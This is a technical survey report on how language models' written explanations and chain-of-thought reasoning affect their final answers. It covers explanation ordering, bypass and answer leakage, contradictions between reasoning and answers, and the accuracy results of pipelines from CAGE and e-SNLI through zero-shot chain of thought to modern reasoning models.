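# How a language model's own explanations affect its answers, and why the two can disagree

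## The order of explanation and answer, and the terms needed

A language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far, adds a token to the end and repeats. For about a decade, researchers have trained and prompted models to give reasons in ordinary prose along with their answers. In this report, an explanation is text that a model writes to justify an answer or to work one out. Other names for it include rationale, natural language explanation and chain of thought.

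The order of explanation and answer matters because a model's output becomes part of its own input. An explanation that comes first is therefore part of the input for the answer. It can make the answer more accurate, lead to a wrong answer, or have no effect. If it has no effect, the answer may be wrong despite sound reasoning or right despite bad reasoning.

### Which text comes first

Let q stand for the question, r for the explanation and a for the answer, and let p(a | q) mean the probability of a given q. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts explaining systems by what they generate first:

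- Answer-then-explain: the model draws a from p(a | q), then r from p(r | q, a).
- Explain-then-answer: the model draws r from p(r | q), then a from p(a | q, r).
- Joint generation: a single model, trained on both, draws the pair from p(r, a | q).

In explain-then-answer, the model writes the explanation r before the answer a, so r is part of the input for a. In answer-then-explain, the answer is fixed before the explanation begins, so the explanation the model writes for a new question cannot affect its answer. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, make this point about prompts that contain a handful of worked examples. They add that explanations in those examples can still affect the answer, because they are in the prompt whichever order the model follows.

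The term "joint generation" doesn't specify whether the explanation r can influence the answer a, because the probability p(r, a | q) can be factored in either order. The explanation can influence the answer if the model writes it first. Some systems use one shared model for both tasks but pass no text between them. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a single network to answer and to explain, with a word at the front of the input to select the task. The explanations act as extra training material and may shape the network's weights, but when the network answers, its input contains no explanation. The same paper has a hybrid in which a model writes one explanation for each candidate answer, and a classifier then scores the candidates with their explanations attached. Each explanation depends on a candidate answer, and the final answer depends on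 the explanations.

Even when a model writes its explanation first, it may also choose its answer before the explanation is finished. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) tests the objection that a model must already have a conclusion in order to argue for it. In the experiment, one network was trained to write explanations without ever seeing the answers, and another was trained to produce answers and explanations together. A separate network then tried to predict the right answer from each network's explanations. On one set of commonsense questions, it was right 53% of the time with the first network's explanations and 62% with the second's. Learning to answer therefore made the right answer easier to predict from the explanations, so the model plausibly does some of its deciding before or while it writes the explanation.

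### Reasoning models have the same two parts

A reasoning model is trained to write long thinking text before its visible reply. In this text, the model backtracks, tries alternatives and changes its conclusion partway more often than models did in the explanations of 2020. But thinking text still comes between the question and the answer, as those explanations did.

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, write the output as M(x) = (T, G, y), where x is the prompt, T the thinking text, G an optional further explanation after the thinking ends, and y the final answer. G and y together make up the answer stage. T corresponds to r and y to a, but G has no counterpart. Their experiments on edited thinking text confirm that a model can do new reasoning after its thinking text is complete, and that reasoning may reach a different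 conclusion.

### The probability of an answer, and the way around the explanation

With sampling switched on, a model writes a different explanation on each run. Its chance of ending at a particular answer is then an average over all the explanations it might have written:

p(a | q) = Σᵣ p(r | q) · p(a | q, r)

The formula multiplies the probability that the model writes an explanation r by the probability that it gives answer a once r is in its input, then adds up these products over every possible r. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for thinking text and warns against confusing the left-hand side, which is the probability that the whole pipeline produces a, with the probability that the same model would produce a if it answered at once, with no thinking text. The difference between these two probabilities is the effect of explaining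 first. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, since r ranges over all possible strings, so the paper estimates it with a few sampled thinking texts per question. A single transcript shows only one term of the sum, and ten runs that all end in "yes" may have passed through ten different explanations, one or two of which pointed to "no".

The second factor, p(a | q, r), conditions the answer on both the question q and the explanation r. The formula doesn't require the answer to depend on r, so the model can answer from q alone.

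*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) describes four causal structures that a model might follow. The question is held fixed, while the rest of the prompt (task instructions and worked examples) may influence the output. In a causal chain, the instructions affect the explanation, and the explanation alone determines the answer. In a common-cause structure, the instructions affect both the explanation and the answer, but neither of those affects the other. In full connection, the instructions affect both, and the explanation also affects the answer. In isolation, neither the instructions nor the explanation affects the answer, which comes from the question or from chance. A standard language model has full connection because every earlier token can affect every later one, but training can make it behave like any of the other three. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) applies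 the same scheme to reasoning models and describes the common-cause case as an explanation of a belief the model already holds.

A bypassed explanation usually looks fine. If the model writes an argument for "yes" but would have answered "yes" anyway, the transcript looks the same as one in which the argument determined the answer. The bypass is visible only when the explanation supports one answer and the model gives another.

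One remedy is to remove q from the answer step. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or leaves it open. One network wrote an explanation from the two sentences, and a second chose the label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell from 83.96%, for a network that chose the label first, to about 81.6 or 81.7%, depending on the design of the explaining network. The drop is small, but the task suits the method unusually well because most explanations in the dataset make their label obvious. Some explanations fit more than one label. For example, "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "a woman is in the park" entails that a person is there and why it contradicts the claim that no person is there.

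In other experiments, leaving out the question lowers accuracy more. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave an answering network human-written explanations, with and without the question. Adding the question raised accuracy by 1 point on natural language inference and by 6 and 12 points on two versions of a commonsense question set. One of those explanations, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time", is of little use without the question. Designers therefore have a good reason to include the question, but doing so also lets the network bypass the explanation.

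Removing q also leaves a different weakness, answer leakage, where the explanation contains the answer and the second step only has to copy it. Hase and colleagues, using a model as the reader, estimate that the explanation alone reveals the answer for about 97% of the human-written explanations in the inference dataset and about 85% of those for commonsense questions. In these cases the answer step depends completely on r, but the answer is already decided when r is written.

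Bypass can also be a matter of degree. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) measures how much interventions at the explanation's tokens affect the model's decision, and how much the same interventions at control tokens affect it. It subtracts the control effect from the explanation effect, divides the difference by the sum of the two, and sets any negative result to zero. The result is the share that runs through the explanation, and bypass is one minus that share.

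### Correctness, agreement and faithfulness

Three separate questions arise about any explanation and answer, and papers do not always keep them apart.

An answer is correct if it matches the facts, or the passage the question is about. The same test applies to each claim in the explanation and to the stated conclusion, which is the answer a reader would draw from the explanation alone. The explanation and the final answer agree if the final answer matches the stated conclusion. Most papers call this consistency. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Sun separates faithfulness from plausibility, since an explanation can be fluent and persuasive to a reader while leaving out what led the model to its answer.

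Ye and Durrett give an example in which an answer from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, contradicted the model's own explanation. The model was asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older, and was given passages containing their birth dates. Its explanation said that Atzerodt was born on June 12, 1835 and Johnson on December 29, 1808. Both claims are correct because they match the passages. Together they imply the correct conclusion, that Johnson was older, although the model never wrote it down. The model's answer was Atzerodt, which is wrong.

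An answer can contradict the meaning of an explanation and still depend on its words, so a contradiction does not show that the explanation had no influence. In a made-up algebra case in *TrAC* (2026), the explanation stops at x − 2 = 8, which supports 10, but the model returns 8. The model may well have taken the 8 from the explanation, where it is the last number. Agreement does not establish faithfulness either, because, as noted above, a model that bypasses r will often agree with it.

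Definitions of agreement also differ on borderline cases. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that reason about images, counts a response as inconsistent if the thinking text and the answer point to different values, or if the thinking text never reaches a conclusion that a judge can extract. It reports an inconsistency rate of 100% for one small model on a set of visual puzzles. That rate probably includes more than contradictions, since the paper notes that small models may write empty or incomplete reasoning.

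### What forced agreement does to accuracy

One way to remove contradictions is to replace the answer with the stated conclusion whenever the two differ. Whether this helps depends on which of the two tends to be right. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) sorts responses into four groups by whether the thinking text concludes correctly and whether the answer is correct.

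As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model answers yes/no questions and its stated conclusion is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that its answer is correct 95% of the time after a right conclusion and 20% of the time after a wrong one.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stated conclusion right | 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% (agreement) | 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5% (contradiction) |
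| Stated conclusion wrong | 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% (contradiction) | 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% (agreement) |

Accuracy is 66.5% + 6% = 72.5%, and 3.5% + 6% = 9.5% of responses contain contradictions. Replacing every answer with the stated conclusion eliminates the contradictions but lowers accuracy by 2.5 points to 70%, the rate at which the conclusions are right. The replacement corrects the 3.5% of responses where only the answer was wrong, but introduces errors in the 6% where only the conclusion was wrong. In the largest group of errors, 24% of responses, the answer matches a wrong conclusion, so no check for contradictions will find them.

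For the general case, let c be the probability that the stated conclusion is right, h the probability of a right answer after a right conclusion, and k the probability of a right answer after a wrong one. Accuracy without forcing is c·h + (1 − c)·k. With forcing it is c. Subtracting the second from the first, forced agreement costs accuracy when

(1 − c)·k > c·(1 − h)

The left side is the share of responses in which a right answer contradicts a wrong conclusion, and the right side is the share in which a wrong answer contradicts a right conclusion. So forcing does harm exactly when, among the contradictions, the final answer is right more often than the stated conclusion. The condition also holds for questions with many options, where the explanation and the answer can contradict each other and both be wrong, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy.

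The condition rearranges to c < k / (k + 1 − h). With the illustration's h and k, the threshold is 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%. A model whose conclusions were right 90% of the time would score 87.5% if left alone and 90% if forced to answer in line with them, so contradicting its conclusions would now lower its score.

Cao and colleagues found that when a model's final answer differed from the one its thinking text implied, the final answer was correct more often. Their training rewarded correct answers and correct format, but nothing in it kept the thinking text consistent with the answer. Xiong and colleagues describe one way this can happen. The thinking text may reach the right result midway and then end on a wrong one, and the answer stage can still use the earlier result.

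Li and colleagues tried a version of the fix in which the model regenerated its answer to match the thinking text, and accuracy dropped by 2.6 and 1.7 points on two multiple-choice sets. The drop is weaker evidence about the inequality than it appears, because the method did not reliably force answers to match the stated conclusion. In their dialogues, a simulated user kept pushing back, sometimes with a specific wrong option, and they attribute the loss to regenerated answers that picked up the wrong option from the thinking text.

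The inequality also applies only if the explanations stay the same. Training a model to agree with itself changes the explanations it writes, and therefore c, so accuracy can rise even when overwriting the answers would have lowered it.

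## Passing a generated explanation to a second step

In a two-stage pipeline, one step writes an explanation and a separate step reads it and answers. For the first of these pipelines, researchers trained a different network for each step. Between 2020 and 2022, prompts replaced this training, and one model could do both steps. A reasoning model now does both in one continuous output.

### CAGE: GPT explains and BERT answers

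In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) built a pipeline called CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations). They tested it on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, mainly using a version with 9,500 questions and three choices each.

The researchers first needed human explanations for a model to learn from. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw each question with its choices, the right answer and the prompt "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" They highlighted the relevant words in the question and then wrote a short explanation. Software blocked explanations that had fewer than four words or only copied the question or a choice. The researchers deleted formulaic ones, such as a statement that the answer is the only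 correct option, and had workers write new ones. The dataset, called Common Sense Explanations or CoS-E, has one explanation for each of 7,610 training questions and 950 development questions. The researchers kept the development questions out of training and used them to compare designs. For a question about why nobody could understand a man who had got drunk, the right choice was "slurred speech" and the worker wrote, "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking."

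The explaining model was GPT, a language model that OpenAI released in 2018. The researchers fine-tuned it (continued its training on new material) with inputs of this form:

q, c0, c1, or c2? commonsense says

Here q is the question and c0, c1 and c2 are the choices. Nothing in the input marks the right one. GPT learned to continue this text with the worker's explanation e. Training adjusted the network's weights Θ to maximize

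Σᵢ log P(eᵢ | eᵢ₋ₖ, …, eᵢ₋₁, C; Θ)

where C is the input above, eᵢ is the i-th token of the explanation, and k is the number of earlier tokens the model can take into account, which always covered the whole explanation. The sum is high when GPT assigns a high probability to each token the worker wrote. It has no term for whether the explanation is true or whether it helps anyone pick the right choice.

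GPT then wrote an explanation of up to 20 tokens for every training and development question. The second model was BERT, a Google network suited to classification. For each question, BERT received three inputs, one per answer choice. Each input contained the question, the generated explanation and that choice, divided by separators. A small classifier on top of BERT scored each input. In the notation of the previous section, GPT generated the explanation r from p(r | q), and BERT provided the answer a from p(a | q, r). Because BERT also received the question, it could answer without using the explanation.

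Accuracy on the development questions depended on which explanations BERT received, and when:

| Explanations in training | Explanations at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 63.8% |
| Human | None | 65.5% |
| Generated | Generated | 72.6% |
| Human | Human | 89.8% |

Using human explanations only during training raised accuracy by 1.7 points. Using generated explanations during both training and evaluation raised it by 8.8 points, or about 84 more correct answers out of 950. On the separate test set, CAGE scored 64.7%, about ten points above the previous best, a GPT model that answered directly and scored 54.8%. That difference also reflects the change from GPT to BERT as the answering model. A closer comparison is with BERT trained on human explanations but given none at test time, which scored 60.2%, 4.5 points below CAGE.

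The gain did not carry over to a harder version of CommonsenseQA with five choices, where CAGE scored 55.7%, against 56.7% for BERT without explanations and 58.2% for BERT with human explanations in training only. The generated explanations had no obvious faults, and for many of the questions BERT got wrong, the explanation contained the right answer. When the question was where to keep spare linens near one's socks, GPT wrote that a "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens", but BERT did not choose "dresser drawers". This is the kind of contradiction defined earlier, and CAGE was one of the first systems that could produce it. Rajani and colleagues suggest that joining the explanation to the question may not be enough to direct the classifier to the relevant part.

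The explanations still affected BERT's answers. When the researchers rewrote 50 explanations to be misleading, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, well below the 50% BERT reached without any.

### Why 89.8% is not a ceiling for generated explanations

The last row of the table may overstate what explaining first could achieve. Rajani and colleagues call the comparison unfair because the workers knew the right answer when they wrote their explanations, while GPT did not. In 58% of cases, the worker's explanation contained the right answer word for word, so BERT only had to match it to a choice. Counting word-for-word matches also underestimates answer leakage, since a paraphrase can reveal the answer too. Hase and colleagues' estimate for commonsense explanations, which allows for paraphrases, is about 85%.

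Two further tests support this. When the human explanation replaced the question, BERT still scored 84.5%, so it could usually find the answer without seeing the question. The researchers also used only the 23% of explanations that shared no word with any choice. Accuracy was then 67.6%, above the 63.8% for no explanations but far below 89.8%. Explanations that don't name a choice therefore carry some useful information. Part of the drop may come from having fewer explanations.

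GPT's explanations revealed less about the answer. They named at least one of the choices 43% of the time, and only about a fifth of those named the choice BERT picked. When people guessed the answer from the explanation alone, they matched BERT's choice 42% of the time with GPT's explanations and the right answer 52% of the time with the human ones. That 52% is surprisingly low compared with BERT's 84.5%, though the two tests are not identical. BERT had trained on thousands of these explanations and may have learned patterns in how workers wrote them.

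The researchers also trained GPT to write the explanation after being given the answer. Its input ended in "a because" instead of "commonsense says", where a was the right answer during training and the predicted answer afterwards. They call this variant rationalization, and use "reasoning" only for explanations written before there is an answer. They report that rationalization beat the previous best result by 6 points. Since the answer came before the explanation, any such gain must come from training or from the choice of model.

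The two variants often produced nearly the same sentence. For a question about where a hiker packs his food, the reasoning explanation was "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies", and the rationalization was "a backpack is used to carry food and supplies". People guessed the answer equally often from either kind of explanation. A reader therefore could not tell from the text whether GPT had the answer before it began to write.

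### e-SNLI and the cost of explaining first

A year before CAGE, Camburu and colleagues found in the e-SNLI experiments described earlier that explaining first lowered accuracy by a little over two points. The better of their two explaining networks used attention, which lets a network weigh individual words of the two sentences as it writes.

The answering network chose the right label 96.83% of the time when people had written the explanation, about 15 points more often than with the best generated explanations, so the network was not the weak point. As with CoS-E, the human writers knew the answer, so 96.83% is not a fair upper limit for generated explanations.

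The researchers graded explanations for the first 100 test examples, counting only those with a correct label. Attention raised the share of correct explanations from 49.8% to 64.27%, but raised label accuracy by only 0.12 points. Label accuracy probably changed so little because an explanation's wording can indicate a label even when its content is wrong. The human writers often used set phrases, such as "Just because ... doesn't mean ..." when the first sentence neither proved nor ruled out the second. The researchers had the most formulaic explanations, about 11% of the dataset, rewritten.

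Explaining first did produce better explanations. Only 34.68% of the explanations were correct in the system that chose its label first. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers selected that system for its label accuracy and the explain-first systems for how well they predicted human explanations.

Two differences between the systems probably account for much of the contrast with CAGE. BERT received the question along with the explanation, so a bad explanation did not remove the information it needed. GPT could also supply facts from its earlier training on a large body of text, and commonsense questions often depend on facts they don't state. In natural language inference, the two sentences already contain most of the relevant information, and an explanation mainly rearranges it. The five-choice result gives some reason to doubt this account, since GPT had the same knowledge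 there and its explanations did not help.

### Prompts in place of training

*Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk* (Shwartz, West and colleagues, 2020) uses no human explanations, whereas CAGE needed thousands for one dataset. In self-talk, a language model writes questions about the problem and answers them, and its answers become extra context. Neither this model nor the one that scores the answer choices is trained on the task.

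One of their examples asks which of two people, Brett and Ian, found a job less quickly after graduation, given that one of them had done an internship. The pipeline runs as follows:

1. The researchers add the start of a question to the problem, such as "What is the purpose of", and the model completes it with up to six tokens: "What is the purpose of the internship?" It does this five times for each opening.
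2. They replace the opening with a matching start of an answer, "The purpose of the internship is", and the model completes that with up to ten tokens. It writes ten answers to each question. These answers are the clarifications, and the pipeline discards the questions.
3. A scoring model, which may be the same one, reads the problem with each clarification and each choice filled in. It computes the average of −log₂ p over the tokens, which is low for text the model finds probable.
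4. Each choice keeps its lowest score across all the clarifications, and the choice with the lowest score overall becomes the answer.

The last step favours whichever clarification most strongly supports some choice. It does not check whether the clarification is true.

Self-talk clearly improved results on four of six tasks. Accuracy on test questions rose from 50.6% to 58.0% for the timing of events, from 63.4% to 69.5% for physical common sense, and from 41.1% to 43.9% for social situations. On the development questions from a small set about causes and effects, it rose from 53.0% to 66.0%. Accuracy hardly changed on WinoGrande, the source of the Brett and Ian example, and fell from 34.0% to 26.9% on CommonsenseQA. These figures are for the best combinations of models, so some comparisons also involve a change of scoring model. Averaged over scoring models, accuracy rose by about 4 points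 on the physical questions and fell by between 3 and 4 on CommonsenseQA.

Shwartz and colleagues then asked people to judge clarifications that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The judges found most of them relevant and factually correct, but found only 40% of them helpful. Some of the others may have worked by adding words that made the right choice more probable, without giving a reason for it.

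*Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) replaced the fixed question openings with five worked examples per task. Each pairs a question with a statement that helps answer it. For a question about how many wings a penguin has, the statement is "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird." The researchers avoided "Penguins have two wings" because it would have taught the model to give away the answer.

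The examples and a new question go into GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT, which usually writes 20 statements. The pipeline puts each statement in front of the question and gives the result to an answering model. With q₀ as the bare question and q₁ to q_M as the versions with statements, the final answer is

â = argmaxₐ maxₘ p(a | qₘ)

The pipeline picks the choice that gets the highest probability in any single version of the question, including the bare question with no statement added. If the bare question produces the most confident answer, the statements have no effect, so it is possible to see when this pipeline bypasses its explanations.

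The answering models were T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned on question answering:

| Questions | Answering model | Question alone | With statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of everyday things | T5 | 64.05% | 72.47% |
| CommonsenseQA (development) | T5 | 39.89% | 47.26% |
| Grade-school science | T5 | 44.89% | 55.00% |
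| CommonsenseQA (development) | Fine-tuned | 85.18% | 85.34% |
| True or false common sense | Fine-tuned | 70.2% | 73.03% |
| Grade-school science | Fine-tuned | 76.74% | 80.33% |

The gains are 7 to 10 points without fine-tuning and 0 to 4 points with it. Random sentences from GPT-3 cut T5's score on CommonsenseQA to 21.79%, so extra text alone does not explain the improvement. Liu and colleagues also ran self-talk's question openings through GPT-3 and gave the output to T5. This raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA to 45.37%, whereas self-talk had originally lowered it. The earlier loss therefore seems to come more from the weaker models of 2020 than from the method.

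Larger models wrote more helpful statements. On the number questions, statements from the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, improved T5's score by 10.5 points. Those from a version with 6.7 billion improved it by 5.0, and those from the two smallest versions gave no significant gain. GPT-3 also improved by 9.0 points when it read its own statements, so the benefit wasn't limited to a large model helping a small one. GPT-3 had the knowledge in its weights with or without the statements, but writing it out first made it more usable. Of the results from these pipelines, this one is the closest to how a modern reasoning model works.

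Human judges also rated these statements higher than self-talk's clarifications. They found 93% helpful among those that had corrected a wrong answer.

### Two prompts to the same model

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) also removed the worked examples. Its method, zero-shot chain of thought, prompts the same model twice.

The first prompt contains the question and the words "Let's think step by step." The model continues with an explanation. The second prompt repeats the first and adds the explanation and a phrase that asks for the answer in a particular form. For arithmetic, the phrase is "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and for questions with five choices, it is "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". The model completes the phrase, and a program takes the first number or capital letter from the completion. If the model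 writes "probably 375 and 376", the program records 375.

The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Google's PaLM improved from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the first prompt. On MultiArith, "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, while an irrelevant remark about a good restaurant gave 17.5%, about the same as no explanation.

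The wording of the second prompt can also change the measured gain. Kojima and colleagues repeated their tests with the plain phrase "The answer is". On MultiArith the improvement stayed about as large, from 22.7% to 79.3%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, the score rose from 12.7% without an explanation to 54.8% with one when they used the form-specific phrases, but fell slightly, from 54.3% to 52.3%, with the plain phrase. Guessing would score far above 12.7%, so most of the apparent 42-point gain probably came from outputs that the program could not read as yes or no.

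Extraction can produce a single answer even when the explanation doesn't choose one. When asked what is necessary for getting in shape, the model listed exercise, diet and sleep, then completed the second prompt with "B, C, and D". Under the first-letter rule, the recorded answer is B, exercise, which happens to be correct.

Prompts with worked examples don't need a separate extraction step, because the examples end in a fixed phrase and the model copies the pattern. Only that phrase then separates the explanation from the answer in the output.

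### The hand-over inside a reasoning model

Reasoning models make that division part of their format. DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with a template that called for reasoning inside one pair of tags, then an answer inside another. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward combined a score for getting the final answer right with a score for using the tags correctly. In CAGE, GPT learned to write explanations from human examples, and BERT learned separately to read them. R1-Zero learned both under a single reward, which did not check whether the answer followed from the reasoning text.

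OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use labelled channels for the same purpose. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) explains that each output typically begins in an analysis channel and ends in a final channel for the user. The researchers fine-tuned a model to answer directly by inserting the final channel's header themselves.

The tag that closes the thinking text serves the same purpose as the second prompt in zero-shot chain of thought, and software can insert it at any point. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a setting that limits the length of the thinking text. When a model reaches the limit, the software stops it, adds a sentence saying that the user has limited time and the model must give its solution now, and closes the thinking text. The model then answers from what it has written so far. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers did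 not directly train the ability to answer from unfinished thinking, which appeared after they trained the model to work both with and without thinking text. To switch thinking off, the software supplies an empty thinking block and the model responds right after it, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) control when the model moves from its explanation to its answer. They can end the explanation by appending its closing marker and, optionally, "Final Answer:", or extend it by blocking the marker and appending "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait", it counted again and found three. With this control, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, which is only two more of the test's 30 problems.

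Some of these methods use nearly the same wording as the 2022 procedure. In *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025), the inserted message is "Time's Up!" followed by "Therefore, the final answer is:". *REChart* (2026), which tests models on editing charts, describes its procedure as two-stage decoding, in which the model reasons up to a token limit and the software then adds "Time is up." and the closing marker.

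Because the hand-over can happen anywhere, researchers can also ask for an answer at several points in the same thinking text. *ThinkJev* (2026) copies the model's state after 128, 256, 512 tokens and so on, ends each copy with the same sentence, and reads the answer. One run shows how the answer changes as the explanation grows. Researchers can also separate the two stages again by giving one model's thinking text to another model.

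The inserted words may affect the answer. Qwen3's stop sentence mentions limited time, so *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) includes a control in which the software adds only the closing tag. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) measures this kind of effect more directly. Thinking raised the accuracy of all 13 models in its image tests, but several of them, including Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma 4, were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate with the thinking prompt and an empty thought than with thinking switched off. Neither condition contains any explanation, so the loss comes from the format. A comparison between a model with and without thinking can include this format effect.

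Sometimes a model never finishes its explanation, so it never reaches the answer step. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), Qwen3-8B had 256 tokens for its whole output on GSM8K. It scored 87.5% with thinking off and 18.0% with thinking on, because 98.6% of the thinking responses ran into the limit. The few that finished were all correct. Accuracy with thinking on caught up only at 2,048 tokens. Limiting only the thinking text avoids this problem because it leaves room for the answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) used such a limit for another reason. Small Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models sometimes never closed their thinking text, and their scores were close to zero without the limit.

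The second step can receive an explanation and still contradict it. When Qwen3's developers prepared the first examples of long reasoning for its training, they removed responses whose thinking text was inconsistent with the summary that followed, and responses with wrong final answers.

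## Where explaining first raises accuracy and where it does not

### Three reading tasks in 2022

Ye and Durrett's birth-date example comes from a larger experiment on whether explanations help a model answer questions about a short text. They gave four models 250 questions from each of three datasets. Every prompt began with worked examples that had either no explanations or an explanation before or after each answer.

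Each item in the synthetic dataset is a list of short statements, such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", followed by a question about who hangs out with a student. A good explanation repeats the two statements needed to answer the question. HotpotQA questions need facts from two paragraphs, and the adversarial version used here adds two misleading paragraphs. The third dataset is e-SNLI. The models were OPT, an open model from Meta about the size of GPT-3, and three OpenAI models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

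| Dataset | Model | No explanation | Explanation first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | OPT | 40.5 | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| Synthetic | GPT-3 | 49.5 | 47.1 | 51.3 |
| Synthetic | InstructGPT | 54.8 | 58.5 | 53.6 |
| Synthetic | text-davinci-002 | 72.0 | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| HotpotQA | OPT | 49.7 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-3 | 49.1 | 54.1 | 48.7 |
| HotpotQA | InstructGPT | 53.2 | 58.2 | 51.5 |
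| HotpotQA | text-davinci-002 | 77.7 | 82.4 | 77.2 |
| e-SNLI | OPT | 44.0 | 39.3 | 43.4 |
| e-SNLI | GPT-3 | 43.3 | 40.4 | 48.7 |
| e-SNLI | InstructGPT | 56.8 | 41.8 | 59.4 |
| e-SNLI | text-davinci-002 | 69.1 | 75.6 | 69.4 |

Only text-davinci-002 gained from explaining first on all three datasets. Scores often changed by several points with the choice of worked examples, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. InstructGPT's 15-point loss on e-SNLI is too large to attribute to that choice. It scored 59.4% when its prompt included the same kind of explanations but it answered first, so the harm came from having to write an explanation before answering.

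On the synthetic questions, text-davinci-002 gained 14.9 points when it explained first and 9.1 when it answered first. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the explanations in the worked examples rather than from the model's own. OpenAI had not published how this model differed from InstructGPT, and Ye and Durrett did not speculate about the difference.

They also scored the explanations. A factual explanation matches the text of the question, and agreement has the meaning defined earlier. On the synthetic dataset, simple rules could check both:

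| Model | Factual, explanation first | Factual, answer first | Agreement, explanation first | Agreement, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 77.2% | 64.0% | 47.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT-3 | 59.2% | 52.4% | 64.8% | 83.2% |
| InstructGPT | 72.8% | 51.6% | 64.8% | 95.2% |
| text-davinci-002 | 91.6% | 83.2% | 85.2% | 96.4% |

OPT's explanations were factual 77.2% of the time, but its answers followed from them only 47.2% of the time. So in at least 30% of its responses, OPT wrote a factual explanation, which became part of its input, and then gave an answer that did not follow from it. Some of those explanations may have been true but irrelevant, such as one about who agrees with a student when the question asks who hangs out with one.

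When the models answered first, all four gave explanations that agreed with their answers more often but were factual less often. One would expect this if a model settles on an answer and then writes whatever supports it. HotpotQA did not show this trade-off. On that dataset, InstructGPT's explanations were factual 79.6% of the time when it explained first, compared with 69.2% when it answered first, and agreed with its answers 91.2% of the time, compared with 82.0%. On e-SNLI, where Ye and Durrett checked only the answer-first order, agreement was 98.8%.

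A non-factual explanation usually came with a wrong answer. On the synthetic questions with the explanation first, the published figures imply that this was true of between 65% and 84% of non-factual explanations, depending on the model. Agreement between the explanation and the answer was a weaker signal. For InstructGPT on HotpotQA, factuality matched correctness 80.0% of the time and agreement matched it 68.4% of the time. Ye and Durrett then used factuality to correct answers, a method covered later with the other remedies.

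### Gains from intermediate results

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers, giving 1,218 comparisons in total. Explaining first added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those a program could solve, such as sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. Even this small gain may overstate the benefit of explaining first, because writing an explanation takes extra computation that a direct method could use in other ways, such as combining answers from several prompts.

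The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave a similar result. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande showed little or no gain. Of 182 comparisons on knowledge, common sense and looser kinds of reasoning, 59 showed a statistically significant improvement, and 26 of those were on two broad exam-style sets, MMLU and MMLU Pro. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in either the question text or the model's response.

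To find out why explaining first helps with calculation, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney reports 48 people at an event, overstating the number by 20%. Planning means setting up the equation 1.2n = 48, and execution means solving it to get n = 40. The researchers had models write their plans as Python programs, or as logical formulas for logic puzzles. The model then answered directly from the plan, worked through it step by step, or passed it to software to run.

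On many of the datasets, a plan alone gave only a small part of the improvement, and working through the steps gave most of it. The software usually did better still. So the explanation helps mainly by adding intermediate results to the input. Once the model has written 40, it can use that number in the next step instead of computing it again. Commonsense questions often have no such result to write down. The explanation may only restate a fact that a strong model can use without writing it, which would also explain why generated statements helped T5 much more before fine-tuning than after.

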